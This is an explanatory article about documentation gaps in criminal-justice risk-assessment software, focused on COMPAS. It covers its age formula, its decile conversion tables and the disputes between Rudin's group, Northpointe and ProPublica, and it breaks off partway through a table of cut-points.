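# When risk-assessment software does not match its vendor's description

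## What a risk score's documentation promises

Risk-assessment software uses facts about a person to estimate how likely an outcome is, such as a missed court date, a new arrest, a dangerous infection or an unpaid loan. Judges, jail staff, nurses and lenders consult the estimate when deciding whom to release, watch, treat or refuse. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, surveyed the tools used in criminal justice in its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. The report describes them as statistical models that turn a person's features into numbers and combine them into a score. Many of the tools consist of a weighted sum and a lookup table.

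Users know risk-assessment software mainly through its vendor documentation, which is whatever the seller or developer publishes or hands over about a score, such as guides, formulas, conversion tables, accuracy figures, and explanations for the person scored. Sometimes this documentation doesn't match what the software in use computes or achieves, a mismatch called a documentation gap.

The best-known risk-assessment product is COMPAS, which the American company Northpointe (now equivant) developed in 1998 to assess people in the criminal justice system. Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, reports that hundreds of US jurisdictions use it and describes a New Mexico jail where staff score everyone still in custody within 72 hours of admission.

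### From questionnaire to label

An invented score for the chance of a new arrest within two years will show the steps. A probation officer enters the answers of a 30-year-old man: three earlier arrests, one return to custody while on probation, no job, a school diploma. The software first adds related answers into partial scores, or subscales. The arrests and the return to custody give him 4 on a history subscale. Unemployment counts 2 and a missing diploma would count 1, so he gets 2 on a work subscale. The formula then multiplies each subscale, and his age, by a weight and adds the results into a raw score:

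raw score = (0.30 × history) + (0.20 × work) − (0.05 × age) = 1.20 + 0.40 − 1.50 = 0.10

Developers set the weights using data on people whose outcomes they already know, choosing the values that best separate those who were arrested again from those who were not.

An official can learn very little from a raw score of 0.10, because it is not a percentage and some scores are negative. So the software looks the score up in a table of cut-points, the values at which one rank or category ends and the next begins.

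| Raw score up to | −0.40 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decile score | 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Label | low | medium | medium | medium | high | high | high |

The man lands in decile 7, and the judge reads "medium".

Developers build such a table by ranking the raw scores of a comparison population, called the norm group, and dividing the ranking into ten equal parts. A decile score of 7 therefore means that the man scored higher than about 60% of the norm group and lower than about 30%, not that he has a 70% chance of arrest.

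COMPAS also converts a raw score into a decile score. *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a raw score of 0.11, which becomes a decile score of 7. The official sees the converted scores. A sample report from 2006 shows them as horizontal bars on a scale of 1 to 10 for violence, recidivism, failure to appear and community non-compliance.

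The same raw score can fall in a different decile depending on the norm group, the population it is compared with. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) lists eight norm groups, four for men and four for women, drawn from prison and parole, jail, probation, or all of these together. Each agency chooses which to use. Northpointe cautions that if a norm group happened to consist of very violent people, a low decile for violence would not necessarily indicate a low risk of it. The labels also vary by scale, so a decile score of 5 is labeled "medium" for violence and "highly probable" for substance abuse.

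### Who writes the documentation, and for whom

Practitioner guides are for the people who run the questionnaire and act on the result. Northpointe's guide explains what each scale measures, how to read a decile and what treatment a high score might call for. It also prints a formula for the violence score that names the inputs but shows every weight only as the letter *w*. It refers readers to a separate technical manual for a fuller account of the norm group. Other descriptions give no formula. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009), written for a corrections department, describes the failure-to-appear scale in a sentence or two, saying it is based "largely" on earlier failures to appear and a few other things.

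Technical manuals and development reports are written for statisticians and describe which data the developers used and how they chose variables and weights. Validation studies test whether the scores predict anything. The most informative are external validations, which test the score on people and sites whose data were not used to build it. The vendor or an outsider may do the testing. At the New Mexico jail, Northpointe's researchers carried out the 2020 study, and Severson, an outside researcher, repeated it on 40,170 bookings from 2021 to 2024.

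Buyers and policymakers may also get a short accuracy sheet. Stanford Law School (2019) produced one for the Pretrial Release Risk Scale II, a COMPAS score for defendants awaiting trial, and Northpointe's research department reviewed it. The sheet lists the eight factors in the formula. Northpointe said the weights were available to "licensed users and stakeholders".

The person scored is usually told the least about how the score works. Eric Loomis, a defendant whose sentencing judge cited a high COMPAS score when ruling out probation, received the same report as the judge. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the report contained bar charts and a list of 21 questions with his answers, such as the number of his earlier arrests. He could correct a wrong answer but could not see how the answers were used to calculate the scores in the charts.

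Northpointe had declined to disclose that step, saying that COMPAS is proprietary and a trade secret. "Proprietary" loosely means that a company owns something and sets the terms on which others may use or see it. "Trade secret" is a legal term for information that has commercial value because competitors lack it. The law protects that information as long as the owner takes reasonable care to keep it secret. An inventor who wants a patent, by contrast, must publish the method.

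This kind of secrecy can apply to some people and not others. Northpointe's researchers have written that every agency using the instruments already has "full access to all risk variables, logic, scoring processes". Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote this in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* and reply that "agency" does not include the person being scored.

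Developers can choose whether to keep a risk score's workings secret. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), another American pretrial score, has no hidden part. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* lists its nine factors, the points for each and the tables that convert points into scores. On the grid in *PSA Scoring Grids*, hosted by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, one missed hearing in the past two years adds 2 points towards the failure-to-appear score, and a total of 2 points becomes a 3 on a scale from 1 to 6. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to print each person's nine results and three scores on the report. It also forbids staff from calculating the scores by hand, to avoid human error. The software could still contain a mistake, but a defendant could find it by using the grid to recalculate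 the scores from the printed results.

### What an accuracy figure means

Vendors of these tools most often quote the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. For example, suppose two people with a new arrest had raw scores of 0.60 and 0.10, and three people without one had 0.30, −0.20 and −0.70. Of the six possible pairs with one person from each group, the score ranks five correctly and one wrongly (0.10 against 0.30), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

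Northpointe's guide describes AUCs of .65 to .69 as "modest to moderate" accuracy and .70 to .75 as "moderate to strong". At an AUC of .70, if you compare a person who had the predicted outcome with one who did not, the score ranks the wrong person as higher risk three times in ten.

The AUC depends only on how a score orders people. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match what happens. Suppose a hospital's software gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of infection. If about 60 become infected, the score is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 do, it has overstated their risk by a factor of two. Doubling every patient's risk this way would not change the AUC, because their order would stay the same, but a nurse who acts on any warning above 25% would treat many patients unnecessarily. Deciles are ranks, so nobody can check their calibration until someone attaches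 a probability to each.

An accuracy figure also applies to a particular version of a score and a particular population. The Stanford sheet reports an AUC of .711 for the pretrial scale, measured on the same Michigan felony defendants whose records the developers had used to build it. A formula usually performs better on the data used to build it than on new data, and a statistical correction for this lowers the figure to .688. Without age as a factor, the uncorrected and corrected figures are .694 and .673. The version sold in California leaves age out, so .673 is presumably the relevant figure. A buyer who relied on .711 would have placed the product one band too high by Northpointe's own classification. The company knew of no published study of this version's performance beyond its internal development work.

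### Four kinds of gap

The invented score can go wrong in four ways, and it helps to give each a name.

In a formula gap, the software runs the formula its makers intended, but the documentation describes a different one. For example, the guide might describe a steady deduction of 0.05 for each year of age, while the program deducts 0.05 a year up to age 20 and 0.02 a year after that. The 30-year-old's raw score would then be 0.40 instead of 0.10, which would move him to decile 8 and change his label from "medium" to "high". Outside researchers have argued that COMPAS departs from its published formula in how it handles age.

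Software can use the documented formula and still have an input or table gap. The guide may specify arrests while the software counts charges. The man's three arrests could easily produce five charges, which would raise his raw score to 0.70. Or the software may use cut-points from another norm group. If decile 7 ended at 0.05 in that table, his unchanged raw score of 0.10 would put him in the "high" range.

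An implementation error is a fault that makes a program compute something other than the specified formula. For example, if a programmer types a minus sign before the work subscale, the program gives the man a score of −0.70 and labels him "low". OxRec, a reoffending calculator with a public formula, turned out to contain such an error.

An implementation error and a formula gap look the same to an outsider because both produce scores that do not match the description. Telling them apart requires knowing what the developers meant the program to do, which usually takes their internal records or an admission. A formula gap calls for a corrected guide, while an implementation error calls for corrected software and perhaps new scores for everyone the old software scored wrongly.

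The last is an accuracy gap, in which the software computes exactly what the vendor describes but predicts less well than the vendor states. The standard example is the sepsis warning score from the hospital-software company Epic. Responsibility for these gaps is the hardest to assign. Severson, citing earlier research, notes that risk instruments often predict less well in new settings than in their first validation, so a lower figure at a new site need not mean that the original one was false. Responsibility depends largely on whether the vendor presented the original figure as a result from certain places and years or as what any buyer should expect.

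### Scores that work as described

A score can fully match its documentation and still be unjust, or a poor basis for the decision at hand. Northpointe's guide discusses results that probation officers may find odd. In one hypothetical case, a 51-year-old man with several past arrests for assault and other violence, whose first arrest came at 33, falls in decile 3 for future violence. He would be in decile 8 if he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16. The guide also explains that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failed supervision can score medium or high without any arrest for violence. One may well object to this policy, but there is no documentation gap, because the vendor has disclosed that the score treats people this way.

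Loomis's report included an instruction that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. A judge who used a score for either purpose would be misusing the tool, which is a different problem from the vendor describing it inaccurately.

The Partnership on AI makes a related distinction between accuracy, which it defines as performance on the available data, and validity, which depends on whether the data and the prediction fit the real situation. It uses "bias" mainly for predicted probabilities that are too high or too low for particular groups. Such bias is also a documentation gap if the vendor has stated that its probabilities hold equally for all groups.

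### Reasoning from the description

When a risk score's calculation is secret, people have to rely on the vendor's description of it, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court did in Loomis's case. Loomis complained that he could not check how COMPAS had reached his scores. The court conceded that the scores did not explain this, but it cited Northpointe's 2015 practitioner guide, which describes them as resting largely on criminal history, with limited use of factors that can change. The court reasoned that because Loomis could verify his criminal history, he could verify much of what lay behind the scores. It upheld the sentence and required written cautions in future reports, including one about the undisclosed weights. The court's reasoning depends on the guide being accurate. Four years later, Northpointe's researchers, answering criticism of the formula in a newer edition of the guide, wrote that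 the guide "is not intended to be a technical document".

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) point out in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that researchers and other third parties can hardly verify what the maker of a proprietary model writes about it, so a mistake in the documentation can go unnoticed for years and spoil later studies that assume it is correct. A public dispute over whether a score is racially biased may then be based on a formula that the software does not use.

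Some apparent gaps between software and documentation, though, come from outsiders' mistakes. Several critics have described COMPAS as using 137 inputs to predict reoffending. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objects that most of the 137 questionnaire items assess needs, such as housing or treatment, and are not used in the risk score. The 2012 guide supports the company's account, listing 25 items for the general recidivism scale and 28 for the violent one. Bad data can also create the appearance of a gap. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) reports that the pretrial datasets researchers use to test ideas about fairness can contain many measurement biases and errors, and a wrong birth date in such a file will make a correctly computed score look wrong. Anyone who alleges a documentation gap has to rule out misreadings and bad data first.

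## COMPAS and the published age formula

The equation in Northpointe's practitioner guide to COMPAS lowers the predicted risk of violence by the same amount for every year of a person's age. Rudin and colleagues concluded that the software used in Broward County, Florida, instead lowers the score steeply with age through the late teens and hardly at all after 50. They inferred this from a public file of scores without seeing the program, and their conclusion depends on an assumption about questionnaire answers that are not in the file.

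### The printed equation

The equation appears in a part of the guide meant for probation officers who find a violence score hard to believe. Northpointe tells them that it built the score from five characteristics that predicted new offenses against people. Two of them are ages, the person's current age and age at first arrest. The other three are subscales, which measure past violence, past failures to comply with supervision, and problems with work and schooling. The software multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. In slightly different notation from the guide's, that gives:

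raw violence score = (w₁ × past violence) + (w₂ × noncompliance) + (w₃ × work and school problems) − (w₄ × current age) − (w₅ × age at first arrest)

Here w₁ to w₅ are the undisclosed weights. The minus signs mean that a higher age or a later first arrest lowers the score. Higher values of the other inputs raise it.

A formula like this is linear in age. If one more year lowers a 19-year-old's score by 0.05, it lowers a 59-year-old's score by 0.05 too. A note under a table of statistics in the 2012 edition calls the scale "a linear equation", but that doesn't establish that it is linear in age, because statisticians call any sum of weighted terms linear, even if one term is the logarithm of age. The printed equation uses age itself, though, so an officer has no reason to read it any other way.

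Northpointe gives no equation for its other main score, which predicts new offenses of any kind. The guide lists only the main factors, though the same table note applies to this score. A curve in the general score would therefore contradict the documentation less directly than one in the violence score.

### Why the lowest scores should form a straight line

Suppose the weight on current age is 0.03, the weight on age at first arrest is 0.02, and a person with the best possible answers gets 0 on all three subscales. A 20-year-old with those answers who is under arrest for the first time scores −0.6 − 0.4 = −1.0. A 30-year-old in the same position scores −1.5, and a 40-year-old scores −2.0.

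The lowest possible score for a 30-year-old is −1.5, which requires a first arrest at 30 and nothing added by the subscales. A first arrest can't come later than a person's current age, an earlier one raises the score, and the subscales can only add to it. For example, a 30-year-old first arrested at 20 scores −0.9 − 0.4 = −1.3. Someone first arrested at 30 whose job problems add 0.2 also scores −1.3.

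If you plot everyone's raw score against their age, the points should therefore form a cloud with a straight lower edge. In this example the edge drops by 0.05 a year, the sum of the two age weights. The points above it represent people with earlier arrests, records of violence or trouble at work. Because a computer program calculates the scores, there should be no random scatter below the edge, only a few points caused by typing errors in people's ages.

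The more usual method is to fit a statistical model to the scores using whatever facts about people are public. Young defendants tend to have had less work, so if the work answers are missing, the model's estimate of the effect of age will include theirs. The law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin fitted models of this kind. According to Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018), they attributed roughly 60% of the violence score to age and found that average scores decline sharply between 18 and 30. A curved age formula would produce that decline, but so would a straight one if the youngest people have more problems of other kinds. Looking only at the lower edge of the scores avoids this difficulty, because the people there should have no such problems, so in principle the edge shows the effect of age alone.

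### The curve in the Broward data

The scores came from the data behind *Machine Bias*, a 2016 article by the investigative newsroom ProPublica on whether COMPAS is racially biased. ProPublica obtained the scores from the county sheriff's office and published them. The file covers 18,610 people whom the county scored in 2013 and 2014, and Rudin and colleagues used the 11,757 records from the pretrial stage. They added court records from the county clerk to work out some of the questionnaire items themselves, such as new offenses committed on probation.

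They plotted raw score against age for both COMPAS scores, and each plot had a clean, curved lower edge. Most people near that edge had no criminal record and were first arrested at their current age, as the reasoning above predicts.

To describe the curve, the researchers first drew a smooth line along the bottom of the whole cloud of points. They discarded anyone more than 0.05 below the line because the recorded age was probably wrong, which removed fewer than ten people for each score. They then fitted a series of connected straight segments to the lower edge of the group with a first arrest at their current age and no known record. The fit used 92 people for the violence score and 100 for the general score.

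| Score | Age range | Change in raw score per year |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | up to 21.77 | −0.205 |
| Violence | 21.77 to 34.51 | −0.070 |
| Violence | 34.51 to 47.91 | −0.040 |
| Violence | over 47.91 | −0.026 |
| General | up to 33.27 | −0.056 |
| General | 33.27 to 49.82 | −0.033 |
| General | over 49.82 | −0.021 |

The edge of the violence score falls from about −2.29 at age 20 to −3.21 at age 30, a drop of 0.93. Between ages 50 and 60, it falls only 0.26, from −4.17 to −4.43. Under the printed equation, the two drops would be identical. The edge of the general score curves less, falling 0.56 between 20 and 30 and 0.21 between 50 and 60.

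The exact ages at which the segments join deserve little weight. The researchers present the segments as a conjecture and an approximation, and the real curve, if there is one, may be smooth. An earlier draft by Rudin and colleagues puts the joins at ages that differ from these by less than half a year.

### The answers missing from the file

The argument depends on what the researchers call the Data Assumption, which is that for most ages, at least one person in the file was first arrested at their current age and has the lowest possible value on every subscale. If an age has no such person, its lowest point is too high, and the lower edge bends even if the formula is linear.

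A made-up score shows how this happens:

raw score = (−0.05 × age) + (0.2 × job problems)

If the file contains someone with no job problems at each age, the lowest scores at 20, 30 and 40 are −1.0, −1.5 and −2.0, and the edge is straight. If every 20-year-old in the file has at least one job problem, the lowest score at 20 rises to −0.8, and the edge falls by 0.7 over the first ten years and by 0.5 over the next ten. An outsider who saw only ages and scores would conclude that the formula penalizes youth more heavily, even though it is linear.

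Rudin and colleagues could check the assumption only for the inputs they had. For the violence score, they could calculate eight of the nine items on past violence and three of the five on noncompliance. One of the eight was always zero because the statute number they used to identify family violence never appears in the file. For the general score, they had all four items on criminal involvement but none of the ten on substance abuse. They had none of the 12 items on work and education, which both scores use. For the inputs they could check, most ages included people with the lowest values.

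The assumption probably fails for the work and education subscale. Its items include a high school diploma, a current job, a skill or trade, and time spent working or studying in the past year. An 18-year-old still at school may have no diploma, job or trade, even with good prospects. A retired 65-year-old may have no job and no recent months of work. Very low scores on this subscale also appear to be uncommon. In its 2012 guide, Northpointe reports that the lowest possible score is 11, while the average in its norm group was 18.5 and the bottom tenth scored up to 14. Among 6,485 California prisoners, those first arrested at a younger age tended to have more work and education problems, although the correlation was weak (−0.22).

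Comparing the fitted violence curve between ages 18 and 60 with the closest straight line that never rises above it gives an estimate of how large the missing effect would have to be. That line drops by about 0.06 points a year, touches the curve at about age 34 or 35, and is about 0.65 points below it at 18 and 60. So for the printed equation to be right, even the most settled first-time arrestees aged 18 or 60 would need to gain about 0.65 points from the unseen answers, while those in their mid-thirties gained nothing. That is a lot to expect from people who are supposed to have the fewest problems, since the standard deviation of the violence score in Northpointe's norm group, a measure of how widely scores spread, was 0.89. But nobody outside the company knows the weight on work and education, so an effect that large is still possible.

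Rudin and colleagues have better evidence, which is that at some ages as many as seven people share the lowest violence score. If no one at those ages had reached the bottom of the work and education subscale, it would be odd for seven people to tie with nobody below them, so the ties suggest a true floor. The lowest scores also change smoothly with age, whereas gaps in the data would more naturally make them irregular. However, the ties are evidence only at the ages where they occur, and at other ages a single person has the lowest score.

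The researchers also checked whether sample size affected the shape of the plot's lower edge. The file contains many more young people than old ones, and a larger group is more likely to include someone with an extremely low score. They redrew the plot with at most 150 people from each age, and the edge hardly moved. This is more reassuring about the young than the old, because the procedure removes nobody at an age with fewer than 150 people. The edge there could still be too high because the sample is small.

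An unseen answer might also lower a person's score and cancel out a problem elsewhere, which would put the wrong people on the edge. The researchers reject this possibility because the guide gives negative weights only to the two ages. This defense is partly circular, since they dispute the equation in that same guide. They acknowledge the difficulty and reply that it would be strange for any of the other inputs, such as an earlier conviction or a lost job, to reduce a person's predicted risk.

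Even if everyone on the edge belongs there, the curve is not enough to tell which age is responsible, because these people's current age and age at first arrest are the same. The edge shows the two effects added together. The researchers attribute the curve to current age, partly because a plot against age at first arrest has no clean edge. But the software could treat current age as the guide describes, and the curve could come from how it treats age at first arrest.

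The paper also argues, as a fallback, that the documentation can mislead even if COMPAS uses age linearly, because its scores in a typical population are not linear in age. This claim is much weaker, because a guide that prints the correct formula is accurate whatever pattern the scores follow among real people, whose problems vary with age.

On the Broward data alone, a curved formula is the likelier explanation. A straight formula and an unlucky pattern of missing people remain possible.

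### Northpointe's reply and the rejoinder

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe replied in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, the journal that had published the criticism. They objected to reading the equation so closely, but did not state that it was correct, which could have ended the argument. They call the equation part of a "clearly informal description" and fault the critics for mistaking it for a complete technical one, in passages that Rudin and colleagues quote in their rejoinder. Jackson and Mendoza write of the guide that "discussions of appropriate variable transformations are beyond its scope".

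According to the rejoinder, Northpointe also described COMPAS as logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes from a weighted sum, with a small set of transformed features. Transforming a variable means replacing it with some function of itself before applying the weight, such as taking the logarithm of age or cutting age into segments with different slopes. A transformation of age would turn the straight edge into a curve.

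Rudin and colleagues took this as near-confirmation, writing that age "may indeed have been transformed nonlinearly". They suggested that the equation should perhaps have used *f*(age) and *g*(age at first arrest) instead of the plain ages, where *f* and *g* are functions known only to the company. They also rejected the word "informal" because the guide prints an equation.

In its reply, Northpointe concedes that the printed equation does not fully describe how the software calculates the score. The only kind of omission it mentions is the kind its critics had inferred. The mismatch therefore looks like a gap in the published formula. A programming mistake is an unlikely explanation, since the company presents transformations as a deliberate part of the model.

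Northpointe does not say in the quoted passages that it transforms age. The transformed inputs could in principle be the subscales, in which case the curve would need another explanation. The company also does not give the shape of any transformation or confirm the fitted slopes. Its reply makes it very likely, rather than just likely, that the formula is curved in age, but the numbers in the table above are still the critics' estimates.

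Northpointe can reasonably argue that the guide's simplification was acceptable because an officer does not need to know about splines. The guide also hides the weights, so nobody could have used the equation to calculate a score anyway. But the equation appears where officers learn why some scores look wrong, and Northpointe advises them to examine such cases closely and consider overriding the score. An officer who trusts the equation would expect the two years between 19 and 21 to matter as much as the two between 51 and 53. On the fitted curve, the violence score falls by 0.41 between 19 and 21 but by only 0.05 between 51 and 53. The guide could have prevented this mistake, without revealing any secret, by adding a sentence saying that the software adjusts age before weighting it.

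Jackson and Mendoza, the company's researchers, made two other objections that are stronger. The first concerns tests in which Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the scores and checked whether age helped to predict the remainder. Age hardly helped, which they took as a sign that the curve had captured its whole effect. Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that all these tests included age at first arrest. Since that is closely related to current age, a model that has one gains little from adding the other, so the tests show little. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and had not been able to extract one.

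The other objection was that COMPAS counts arrests, while the critics had counted charges. This difference affects the critics' later claims about criminal history.

### Criminal history after subtracting age

Rudin and colleagues removed their estimate of the age effect from both COMPAS scores and tried to explain the remainder with people's criminal records. They had little success and concluded that both scores depend only weakly on criminal history. If true, this would be surprising, because the COMPAS documentation presents criminal history as a main input.

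Later analysis weakened the finding. When the researchers recounted the records for the general score using arrests, the plot of the remainder against criminal involvement showed a somewhat clearer lower edge. In their rejoinder, they acknowledge that cleaner data might reveal the full relationship. At least part of the apparent gap therefore came from their own input data.

Rudin and colleagues also published a list of people with long records and low violence scores. One had 22 earlier arrests and 40 charges, including attempted robbery with a deadly weapon, yet was in decile 1. They argue that such results should be impossible unless someone entered the data wrongly or the software left part of it out. They reason that only the two ages can lower a score, and that the age effect is nearly constant for older people.

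That reasoning doesn't account for where the curve flattens. By the fitted figures, a 60-year-old with a clean record starts at about −4.4, roughly 2.1 points below a 20-year-old. In Northpointe's composite norm group, decile 1 for violence extends up to −2.9, so a long record could add about 1.5 points to a 60-year-old's score and still leave it in decile 1. Data errors may well explain some of the cases, but the published list doesn't give ages, so it can't be used to distinguish errors from the very low scores the formula normally gives older people.

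### The effect on ProPublica's race analysis

The age curve also matters for ProPublica's earlier conclusion about race. When its reporters asked how COMPAS works, Northpointe gave them the basics of the formula but not the calculations, which it called proprietary. ProPublica then relied on two kinds of evidence. It compared errors and found that, among defendants who were not charged again, black defendants had received a higher-risk label more often than white defendants. It also ran a regression, a statistical model meant to isolate the effect of race from that of other characteristics.

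The regression in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) estimates the chance that a person gets a medium or high label on the general score, given race, sex, age, number of earlier offenses, seriousness of the charge and whether the person reoffended within two years. Its coefficient for black defendants was 0.477. The estimated chance is about 18% for a white man aged between 25 and 45 with a felony charge and no earlier or later offenses, and about 26% for a black man with the same characteristics, which is 45% higher. ProPublica defended the 45% figure in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*.

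The model's weak point is how it handles age. ProPublica sorted people into three groups, under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45, and treated everyone in a group as the same age. In Broward County, black defendants were younger when the county scored them, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants. Both medians fall in the middle group, so the regression does not adjust for the difference. On the fitted curve, the general score falls by about 0.34 points between ages 27 and 33. In the middle of the scale, that is between one and two deciles in Northpointe's composite norm group. If the curve is even roughly right, some of the model's estimated race effect must therefore come from age.

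The error in the guide's equation did not cause the flaw in ProPublica's regression, which sorted people into three age groups. Those groups would fit a straight line crudely too. On a line that drops by 0.05 a year, a 27-year-old and a 33-year-old are 0.3 points apart, yet they fall in the same group. In an earlier draft, Rudin and colleagues wrote that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age, as the guide does, but they corrected this to the three groups in the published version. They describe the 
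episode as a case of faulty assumptions about a secret model leading to faulty conclusions. Secrecy did contribute, since ProPublica had no formula to work from, but its reporters had people's exact ages and could have used them.

The most direct way to test whether race played any part once age was properly accounted for would be to rerun ProPublica's regression with a finer treatment of age and see how far the race coefficient, 0.477, falls. Rudin and colleagues reran the regression with the same three age groups on a slightly different set of 5,759 cases and got a similar coefficient, 0.521. They do not report a version with the age curve. Instead, they subtracted the age effect from each raw score and used four prediction methods to estimate the remainder from criminal history and the two ages, with and without race. They then compared the typical size of the errors.

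| Score and method | Typical error without race | Typical error with race |
|---|---|---|
| General, linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| General, random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| General, boosting | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| General, support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |
| Violence, linear model | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Violence, random forest | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Violence, boosting | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Violence, support vector machine | 0.462 | 0.447 |

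Including race improved the predictions by at most about 3%. The researchers concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

Adding race to a model can improve its predictions only slightly even when the difference between groups is larger. Suppose two equally large groups have general scores that differ by 0.22 points on average when everything else in the model is the same. Knowing a person's group lets the model correct its estimate by 0.11 up or down. Because errors combine by their squares, a typical error of 0.573 would fall to √(0.573² − 0.11²), or about 0.562, which is the improvement in the first row of the table. In the middle of the general scale, 0.22 points is about one decile. The figure is only a rough guide because the real data contain several racial groups of unequal size, but race can add little accuracy even if black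 defendants score about a decile higher than comparable white defendants.

Such a difference, if it exists, would not necessarily mean that COMPAS uses race, which is not among the five inputs in the equation. It could come from the answers on work, education and substance abuse, which are missing from the data and which the researchers expected to be closely related to race. It could also come from criminal history, which they measured with charges, while COMPAS uses arrests. They showed that ProPublica's coefficient was an unreliable measure of racial bias, but they did not show that the true figure is near zero.

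ProPublica's comparison of errors does not depend on any assumption about age, so the curve does not affect it. Rudin and colleagues dispute what the comparison shows. They tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. Among people who were not arrested again, this rule wrongly flagged black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white ones, because the black defendants were younger. COMPAS produced a larger difference, and the researchers suggest that age together with other characteristics, such as longer criminal records, might account for the rest. Whether a court should accept a disparity because it comes through age is a question of fairness that a correct formula would not settle.

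### What the company has published since

Northpointe seems not to have changed the equation between editions of its guide. The same five terms appear in the 2012 guide and in the edition that the critics quoted, equivant's *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019). That appears to be the latest public edition, and it came out a year before the exchange in the journal. Severson (2026) still cites a 2019 equivant document when describing COMPAS. The company has continued to defend the product in public. *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars*, a teaching case from the City University of New York, lists a 2024 statement titled "Debunking Misconceptions About the COMPAS Core Instrument".

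In 2020, Rudin and colleagues wrote in their rejoinder that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent, which they welcomed as "a big change". A patent would have settled the matter by requiring the company to publish its method. More than six years later, there is no clear public sign of one, though an application withdrawn early would leave no public trace. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) mentions a California pretrial assessment that Northpointe designed in 2018. It adds up points, so it would be easier to print in full.

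Northpointe's reply stressed that client agencies have full access to the scoring process, so any of them could test whether the violence score is linear in age. The agency would enter four invented people aged 20, 30, 50 and 60, each with a first arrest at their current age and otherwise identical answers. If the printed equation is right, the raw score will fall by the same amount from 20 to 30 as from 50 to 60. If the critics are right, the drop from 20 to 30 will be about three and a half times the drop from 50 to 60.

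## COMPAS and the published conversion table

Northpointe's guide also lists the cut-points for converting raw scores into decile scores. Outsiders can check this step more directly than the age formula because the Broward file gives both scores for each person and the conversion doesn't depend on the missing questionnaire answers.

Van Woerkom and colleagues converted the raw scores in the file using the cut-points in the guide's 2019 edition, then compared the results with the recorded decile scores. The two matched for 2% of failure-to-appear scores, 6% of general scores and 28% of violence scores.

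These figures count only exact matches. A table that placed everyone just one decile too high would therefore match nobody. The low percentages show that something is wrong, but not how far off the deciles are.

### A lower score in a higher decile

COMPAS recommends a supervision level from 1 (low) to 4 (high), based mainly on the risk scores. The researchers came across the problem while testing whether a defendant who scores at least as high as another on every risk scale always gets at least as high a level. They found that 84% of the recommendations were consistent in this sense when they used raw scores, and 100% when they used decile scores.

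That improvement should have been impossible. Deciles rise with the raw score, so a conversion table can put two different raw scores in the same decile, but it can't put the higher score in a lower decile. If one man has higher raw scores than another on every scale, his deciles must be at least as high, so any contradiction in the raw scores should remain after the conversion.

The researchers looked for cases where the contradiction had vanished and printed one pair of men from the file:

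| | Failure to appear | General | Violence | Supervision level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man, raw score | 21 | 0.14 | −0.95 | 3 |
| First man, decile | 3 | 7 | 9 | |
| Second man, raw score | 19 | 0.11 | −1.21 | 4 |
| Second man, decile | 3 | 8 | 8 | |

The second man has the lower raw score on all three scales. His general score of 0.11 was converted to decile 8, which is "high", while the first man's 0.14 was converted to decile 7, which is "medium". The second man also received the highest supervision level. No single conversion table could produce both deciles. In the 2012 edition of Northpointe's guide, decile 6 of the general score ends at 0.00 and decile 7 at 0.20, so both men belong in decile 7, and the second man's decile does not match the guide.

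Van Woerkom and colleagues then measured how well each scale kept its order across the whole file, and found 47% for failure to appear, 23% for the general score and 100% for the violence score. They concluded that the software had converted the violence score consistently, but with cut-points other than the published ones, and that no single set of cut-points could explain the general score.

Only 23% of general scores pass this test, but the other 77% may not all be wrong. A record fails if any other record in the file contradicts it, so one error can make many correct records fail. Suppose ten people have raw scores from 1 to 10 and should be in deciles 1 to 10, but someone enters decile 10 for the lowest scorer. That person now has a higher decile than eight people with higher raw scores. All nine fail the test, so a single mistake lowers the consistency figure to 10%. The match rates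 of 2%, 6% and 28% don't have this weakness because they come from checking each record separately.

### Doubts about the match rates

The match rates have a different problem. Because the violence score kept its order perfectly, the researchers could work out its cut-points from the highest and lowest raw score in each decile. Their cut-points appear below beside the two relevant rows of the 2012 guide. Each number is the top of a decile, rounded to one decimal place.

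| Decile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked out from Broward, labeled violence | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Guide, violence | −2.9 | −2.5 | −2.2 | −2.0 | −1.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Guide, general | −1.3 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

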